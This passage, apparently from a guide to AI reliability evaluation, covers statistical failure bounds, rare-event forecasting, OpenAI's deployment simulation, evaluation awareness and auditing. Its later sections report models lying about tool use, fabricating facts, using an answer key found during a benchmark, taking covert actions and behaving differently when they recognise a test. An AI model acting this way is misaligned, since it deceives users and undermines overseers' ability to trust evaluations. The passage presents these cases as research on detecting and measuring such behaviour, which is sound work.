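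When an expert sends a model a hundred probes, each building on the last, the probes aren't independent, so Kaur counts them as one trial. Requests to an agent that remembers earlier conversations aren't independent either, since a mistake in one can affect the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assumes independent tasks, which suits benchmarks where the model starts each task afresh but not every deployed agent.

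### One failure in a billion flights

Aviation engineers encountered this problem decades ago. The requirement they quote most often for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

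Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to confirm a similar requirement by testing:

1. The system may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission.
2. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is 10 hours divided by one billionth, or 10 billion hours.
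3. Measuring the rate directly means waiting for at least one failure. On a single copy of the system, that takes 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years.
4. Testing several copies at once divides the time by the number of copies. With 10,000 copies, the test takes 114 years.

A single failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than required would take about 340 years of testing on 10,000 copies, without any failures. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

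### Why reliability-growth models do not help

Programs usually improve during testing, because programmers repair faults as they find them. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If the curve were trustworthy, it might make up for some of the missing test hours.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so the decline is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement of one in a billion means a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If extended, the line reaches this level after 23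 repairs.

But programmers can't repair the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, which would take about 340,000 years at the rate the line predicts. Across the six programs, the equivalent wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures depend on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Testing takes so long because common faults appear first, and the faults that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command-and-control system in which the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In several large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running.

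Growth models also usually assume that repairs work. A bad repair can add a fault worse than the one it removed, so Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair.

### Slow systems and cheap copies

Butler and Finelli also described systems that escape their limit. They kept the requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods, assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, and varied how often the system receives an input in real use:

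| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail in ten hours, so its failure probability per input can be higher for the same overall reliability. Testers can also feed it a year's worth of inputs in a moment. The two researchers saw little practical use for this, because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must judge whether each answer is correct.

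The refund agent is much closer to the bottom of that table than to the top. It receives about two requests a minute, so a target of one misdirected payment a month allows a failure probability of one in 100,000 per request. Copies are also much cheaper for the shop than for an aircraft maker, because the shop can run the same weights on many rented machines at once. If a test takes 30 seconds and the shop runs 1,000 copies (invented numbers), 300,000 tests take two and a half hours.

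Grading can take far longer than that. A program can check where each payment went, but a person may have to read the replies to find other severe failures, such as revealing another customer's address. At two minutes per reply, reading 300,000 replies would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

A model can do the first reading. If it has the same error rates as the refund agent's grader, it will miss 20% of real failures, so the shop needs 375,000 tests instead of 300,000. People then check the roughly 7,500 flagged replies, which takes about 250 hours. That is manageable, but the bound now depends on the 20% miss rate, which the shop has to measure on a kind of failure it has hardly ever seen.

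A grader's mistakes have only a moderate effect on the bound when failures are more common. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), an automatic judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 items. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered the upper bound on an agent's success rate from 20% to 18% in one experiment and from 20% to 15% in another.

Cheap copies of the system don't supply realistic inputs either. The shop would need three months to collect 300,000 real requests, and by then its products and thieves' methods may have changed. If a model writes the requests instead, many will be similar, and some kinds of request may be missing. Suppose one real request in 1,000 comes from a thief and the test set contains none. Then even 300,000 tests without a failure set no limit on how often thieves succeed, and up to 100 payments a month could go to them.

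Kaur measured this kind of gap by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. A developer therefore can't apply the rule of three to a benchmark and present the result as a bound for ordinary use. The benchmarks may still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which the sample of ordinary queries doesn't represent. Replaying recorded requests gives a closer match to ordinary use, although future requests may differ from past ones.

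For the refund agent, then, realistic requests are scarcer than computing time.

### What other evidence can add

A shop usually knows something about a new system before testing it, such as how the last version performed, who built the new one or how they tested it. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to examine how much such knowledge can contribute to a reliability claim. In this approach, an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in.

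They begin with an observer who has no prior view. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give it a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for 1,000 more. The same formula holds approximately for requests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the shop has an even chance of getting through the next 3,000 requests without one, less than a day's traffic, and only about a 3% chance of getting through a month.

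A strong prior belief would improve these odds, but the observer needs grounds for it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median of a million hours to the first failure, and the budget allows 1,000 hours of testing. The observer can conclude that the system meets the target only if they essentially believed it before the test started.

A good track record supports a reliability claim less than people tend to expect. If all *n* of a team's earlier systems met their target, and the observer again starts with no view, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five successes out of five, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of similarity between programs. The assumption looks even weaker for learned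 models, given how much the ten retinal models studied by D'Amour and colleagues differed on photographs from a new camera.

Mathematical proof can be much stronger evidence, but only for simple programs with a precise specification. For a system that is too complex to prove correct, Littlewood suggests adding a backup that is simple enough to prove. The Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, has a main protection system that runs on 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

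The shop could have an ordinary program block any refund to an account that did not pay for the order. Suppose the agent tries to misdirect one payment in 10,000, and the shop is 99% sure that the blocking program has no flaw. At worst, a flawed program would let all of these payments through. If a flaw in the program is independent of the agent's mistakes, the probability that a request ends in a misdirected payment is at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. That is equivalent to one misdirected payment every ten months, and demonstrating it by testing alone would take 3 million clean trials.

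But the one-in-a-million figure is an average over two very different possibilities. The shop has a 99% chance of no misdirected payments and, in the worst case, a 1% chance of ten a month. It also needs good reasons to believe the 99%, which are easier to find for a ten-line program than for a language model.

A skilled search for failures can also yield more evidence than the same number of random tests. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign would find a problem 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the 90%, testers need a model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A skilled search also doesn't measure how many of the shop's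 customers will encounter a problem.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not reach

A pass or fail is a crude measure of risk. When the refund agent answers a request correctly, its chance of answering the same request wrongly could still be one in ten or one in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences in probability to predict failures that don't appear in a small test.

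A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query or, for a specific reply, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, so much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest ones. Those highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

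Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, to estimate how the highest elicitation probabilities might rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries. For many distributions, the points should approach a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

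Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the score follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 would elicit a failure about 1.7% of the time.

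The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

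Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The typical error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5.

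The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, that the test is large enough for the straight line to appear, and that the line continues. Only ten points determine the line, so another sample of queries can give quite a different one. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about 90,000 queries, because measuring the true values for billions would cost too much. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, calls evaluating their performance beyond the data "extremely difficult in practice".

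The shop would want to extrapolate from 3,000 tests to 100,000 requests, which is well within the range that Jones and colleagues tried. Even so, with a tenfold error, the shop couldn't tell 10 misdirected payments a month from 20. The method is better suited to warning a developer that a failure will probably appear after release. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more accurate by training the agent so that the worst cases in a large set of tasks fall closer to the line fitted on a small set.

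### Estimating very small probabilities

Other methods estimate a small probability directly, by making the failure more common and then correcting for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much a single sample can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once per request, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

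To avoid taking 10,000 samples, researchers can alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful answers, while 500 from the original would most likely contain none.

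With this technique, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The technique requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original, because the estimate will usually miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. Each estimate covers only one wording of one request, and ordinary rewording changed the probability by several orders of magnitude in some cases.

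In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the unsafe version. They regularly shift effort towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They wanted to know how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token when the input is random.

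One method estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of the model's internal activations and ranks them by how close each comes to producing the target token. It discards those below a threshold, replaces them with slightly varied copies of the rest, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If one activation in ten passes each threshold and there are six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method assumes that a fairly simple statistical distribution describes the activations, and some of the activations it creates may not correspond to any real text.

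Parulekar and Liu also studied how to score such estimates. If the true probability is one in a million and a method returns zero, the squared error is a negligible 10⁻¹², even though the method has missed the failure entirely. On a logarithmic scale, the error would be infinite. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a parameter, α, that sets how heavily it penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss for a tenfold underestimate is about the same as for a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, it is nearly five times as large.

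The choice of α changed which method performed better. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, the new method beat an older method, QLD, on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to estimate too high. A shop worried about thieves might reasonably prefer QLD, but one that has to delay a release after every false alarm might not.

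The evidence for these methods is still thin at the smallest probabilities. To find the true values, earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs, so the value for a one-in-a-billion event is based on only about four occurrences. The three models had between one and four layers, far fewer than current language models, and the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens instead of natural text. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates do not certify a model as safe. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy". None of these experiments estimated the probability of a failure like a misdirected refund, which usually takes several steps and involves the shop's tools as well as the model.

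## Checking whether test results hold in real use

A failure rate measured before release is used to predict how often the system will fail for customers. Even with a correct answer key and plenty of cases, the prediction can be wrong for three reasons. The test may cover too few uses, so that the refund agent passes without ever handling a split payment. The test inputs may be unrepresentative. If the shop tests with fraudulent requests that the last version approved, the test will contain far more fraud than an ordinary month. Or the model may recognise the test, perhaps because the customer's name is "Test User", and behave differently than it would with a real customer.

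*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to deal with all three problems at once. The method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with the current model and replays them with the model that will replace it.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
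2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a fixed grading prompt for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

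A random sample of real conversations is representative of recent use, and the developer can cover more uses by replaying more conversations. The conversations also contain few signs that the model is being tested, because real users wrote them. Each replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

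### What OpenAI forecast, and what happened

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, spanning four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were types of forbidden content, such as harassment, and others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They used GPT-5 to grade the conversations. They excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attachments, so the results describe ordinary chat.

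The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers froze them before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

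OpenAI's older method, called Challenging Prompts, tests a new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only forbidden content. In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate of one kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the older method predicted 7 (54%).

Three of the older method's six misses were in the extremism category. The method's prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change each time. Without that category, simulation still leads, but by much less, with nine out of ten correct against seven out of ten for the older method. When small changes are included as well, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older method in 16.

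Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from almost exact to very poor, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
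| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lies about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%.

### Where the forecasts failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

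The forecasts also failed to beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The team scored each forecast by how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation-based forecasts scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. They scored much better for lying about tools and much worse for fabricated facts, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

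Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the simple assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. That is useful if the main purpose is to catch large changes. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change a lot, so a developer can't use simulation only for those.

The registered analysis also contained two mistakes, which the researchers disclose. They entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple assumption look worse than it was, and they miscalculated the older method's forecasts of rates. With both errors corrected, simulation still forecast rates more accurately than the older method in 6 of 9 categories. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat this result as confirmed.

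### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed it on its own conversations. Only the environment differed from real use, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate comes from the environment. They then compared this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment, where any difference in the rate comes from the conversations.

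Suppose, with invented numbers, that a behaviour really occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies. Replaying the new model on its own conversations gives 15, and replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 10. The unrealistic environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, and using the old conversations lowers it by a further factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3 overall. The two errors can also offset each other. If the old conversations had given 20, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5, even though the environment was just as unrealistic.

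Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, this is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own simulation more easily than it can predict its users. Another round of blind forecasts would show whether the fix works.

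An agent's environment is much harder to copy, because its tools depend on files, databases and websites that keep changing. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. If the shop replayed last month's refund requests with the real payment system connected, it would pay many customers twice.

The OpenAI team had another model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents used by its own staff. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had none of these aids, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the rate was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.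 Realistic runs can still give the wrong failure rates, but when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

### Rare failures, and what outsiders can do

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer behaviour, developers still need to attack the model deliberately and use the methods for forecasting rare failures.

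Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times, so in a sample of 700,000 conversations they can be confident of catching only those with a rate above about one in 35,000. The audit flagged calculator hacking when the team ran it retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the release in which the behaviour first appeared. They note that this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

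Only the developer has recent private conversations. To see how well outsiders could do without them, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

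An outsider usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which the graders use to detect deception. When the graders worked without it, the average WildChat error for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outsider can therefore use public conversations to learn roughly which failures are common. But the conversations are too old and simple to reveal much about agents, and OpenAI has checked them only against its own models.

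### Signs that give a test away

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a clear case involving Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, worked out which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

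Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can spot a test by asking GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own conversations into real use and evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of every group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

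A model that can identify a test when asked may still work through one without considering whether it is being tested. The team therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating. Replaying real conversations appears to remove most of the cues that prompt these thoughts, at least in chat.

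### Whether awareness changes behaviour

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their results. In this study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. After training, the models took fewer covert actions, but they also became more aware of their situation, including the possibility that they were being tested.

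The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affected the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed thoughts about the test and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and that part would not carry over to real use.

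Vishwarupe and colleagues use invented numbers to show how much this could matter. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. If recognising the test lowers the measured rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. Averaging more tests doesn't help. An agent that always follows the refund policy in obvious tests but never in realistic ones averages 50% over equal numbers of each, and so does an agent that follows the policy half the time in both. The shop should therefore report the results of obvious and realistic tests separately.

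*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effects in 37 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers asked each model to tell tests from real conversations, and 24 did better than chance. Given a test and a real conversation, the best model, Qwen3-14B, rated the test as more likely to be a test 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Some of this ability was only a response to formatting. When the researchers mixed the formats, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 62% and several of the better models dropped to about chance.

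The team then sent harmful requests to 35 of the models and changed only the description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the answer, which fits the idea that models behave better in tests. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes models that comply with a harmful request because it seems hypothetical, and others that refuse because they detect a safety test. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

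Changing the wording had a statistically significant effect in only 21 of the 140 comparisons when a model graded the answers. A keyword search of the same answers found a significant effect in just one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies from 2026 found that models' answers depend little on whether their reasoning mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added such statements to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small changes in the answers. But Bharadwaj reports that researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that these statements inflate the measured safety of newer open-weight models.

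Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere.

One explanation is that the researchers changed different things. Removing a sentence from the reasoning leaves the original prompt in place, which may already have influenced the answer. Jonnalagadda (2026) examined this possibility in a draft report on 32,170 runs. In the accompanying post, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, test-like features of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness stated in the reasoning did. This is only weak support because it is a correlation reported by a single independent researcher.

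That explanation doesn't explain the gap between the results of Schoen's group and Knecht's, because both groups edited the reasoning. The gap more likely comes from differences in the models and the behaviours they measured. Schoen's group counted covert actions, and Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that deceptive behaviour is especially likely to disappear when a model recognises a test. On this evidence, a small effect on one model's ordinary answers doesn't mean we should expect a small effect on another model's deception.

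### Awareness that the model does not mention

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but that reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's results for two versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Counting mentions alone would have suggested that awareness fell by about four fifths.

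Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested doesn't solve the problem, because the question may prompt it to consider that possibility. Researchers can also look for awareness in the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models this way. In each model, an internal signal distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, but at least 93.9% of the written outputs contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal on a given prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

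An internal signal shows that a model processes two kinds of prompt differently, but this difference may not affect its behaviour. To check such signals, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print the symbol § whenever it recognised a test, with no mention of the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for predicting the symbol from the model's activations, and none was reliable, even though this model responded mostly to obvious exam-style cues. When a model's output contains no mention of being tested, researchers still have no reliable way to tell whether recognising the test changed its behaviour in a particular run.

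### Monitoring after release

Developers can check a forecast made before release against measurements from real use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI sampled conversations from the 7th to the 21st day after release and ran the same graders it had used for the forecast. If a developer changes the grader between the forecast and the release, a change in the measured rate may only reflect the new grader.

For monitoring, the shop should add to each trace the versions of the model, prompt, tools and grader, the kind of request, and any later event, such as a complaint or a reversed payment. Versions matter because a company may change its prompts between releases. OpenAI did, so Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the variation within a release came from users. The shop needs the later events because a misdirected payment may take weeks to surface. It should count the payment in the month of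 the request and treat the latest month's total as provisional.

Suppose the shop forecasts 10 misdirected payments a month and then finds 20. If the true rate were exactly 10 a month, 20 or more would occur in only 0.3% of months. But if the forecast came from a replay of 100,000 requests that happened to contain 10 failures, the forecast is uncertain too. If the true rate were the same in the replay and in real use, at least 20 of the 30 combined failures would fall in the real month about 5% of the time. Finding 20 failures is still a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than the 0.3% figure suggests. Fourteen failures would not be unusual by either calculation.

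A failure rate can also rise because customers have changed while the agent has stayed the same. In this invented example, more people ask about gift cards in December, and the agent has always handled those requests badly:

| Kind of request | Failure rate | Requests in June | Failures in June | Requests in December | Failures in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | 5.5% | 10,000 | 550 | 30,000 | 1,650 |
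| All others | 0.5% | 90,000 | 450 | 70,000 | 350 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |

The overall failure rate doubles, although the agent is no worse at either kind of request. The shop can detect this by tracking each kind separately. It can also replay the same old requests every week. If failures rise in real use but not in the replay, the customers have probably changed. If they rise in both, something in the system has changed, such as the model, a tool or the grader.

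The shop can look for changes in the agent's decisions before anyone grades them. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing the distribution of a model's responses at release and measuring how far later distributions are from it. One such measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each response's share. If the agent approved 70% of requests, refused 20% and passed 10% to a clerk at release, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%, the total variation is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2, or 0.10.

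This number doesn't measure whether the new decisions are better or worse, so a person still has to read some of the traces. It also depends on the baseline. If approvals rise by one percentage point a month and refusals fall by the same amount, a comparison with the previous month will always give 0.01, which is easy to ignore, but after a year a comparison with the month of release will give 0.12.

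## Having an independent party check the claims

The shop keeps its own traces, chooses its own grader and decides which results to publish, so a customer or a payment company has to take the published failure rate on trust. An audit is a check of a developer's claims by an independent party with stated access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best, but the same procedure would work for a refund agent.

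### The steps of an audit

Suppose the shop's payment company wants evidence before it lets the agent send refunds without a clerk. An audit could go like this (all details invented):

1. Fix the claim. The shop states that its agent misdirected no more than 20 payments in 100,000 requests in June.
2. Fix the standard. A payment counts as misdirected if it went to an account that did not pay for the order, including any cases that surface by the end of August.
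3. Agree the access. The auditor gets all the traces from June, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and a list of refunds from the payment company.
4. Run the tests. A program compares the account on every refund with the account on the order, and people read a random sample of traces.
5. Write the report. It gives the count, the method, the name of whoever paid for the audit, and anything the auditor could not check.
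6. Set the expiry date. The finding lapses after six months, or sooner if the shop changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

The separate list in step 3 lets the auditor detect missing traces. If the shop withheld the traces of 1% of its refunds, an auditor who picked 300 refunds at random from the payment company's list would have a 95% chance of finding at least one without a trace. But if the shop made 70,000 refunds and withheld only the 20 worst traces, the chance would be only about 8%. The auditor should therefore compare the two lists in full.

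Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. They suggest continuous automated monitoring of the system's behaviour, a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident, and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management.

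### Behaviour and compliance

The refund audit measures how a system behaves. An auditor can separately check whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose the shop requires a clerk to review every refund over £500. If the records show that clerks reviewed all of them, the shop passes the rules check, even if the agent sent 200 smaller payments to thieves. The shop could also have a low failure rate in a month when the clerks approved every large refund without reading it.

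Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test a well-controlled public product while the company's staff use an internal version with wider permissions. Two components that are safe separately might be unsafe together. A company might also protect its product well but its model weights badly, so a thief could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

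### What queries, internals and records can show

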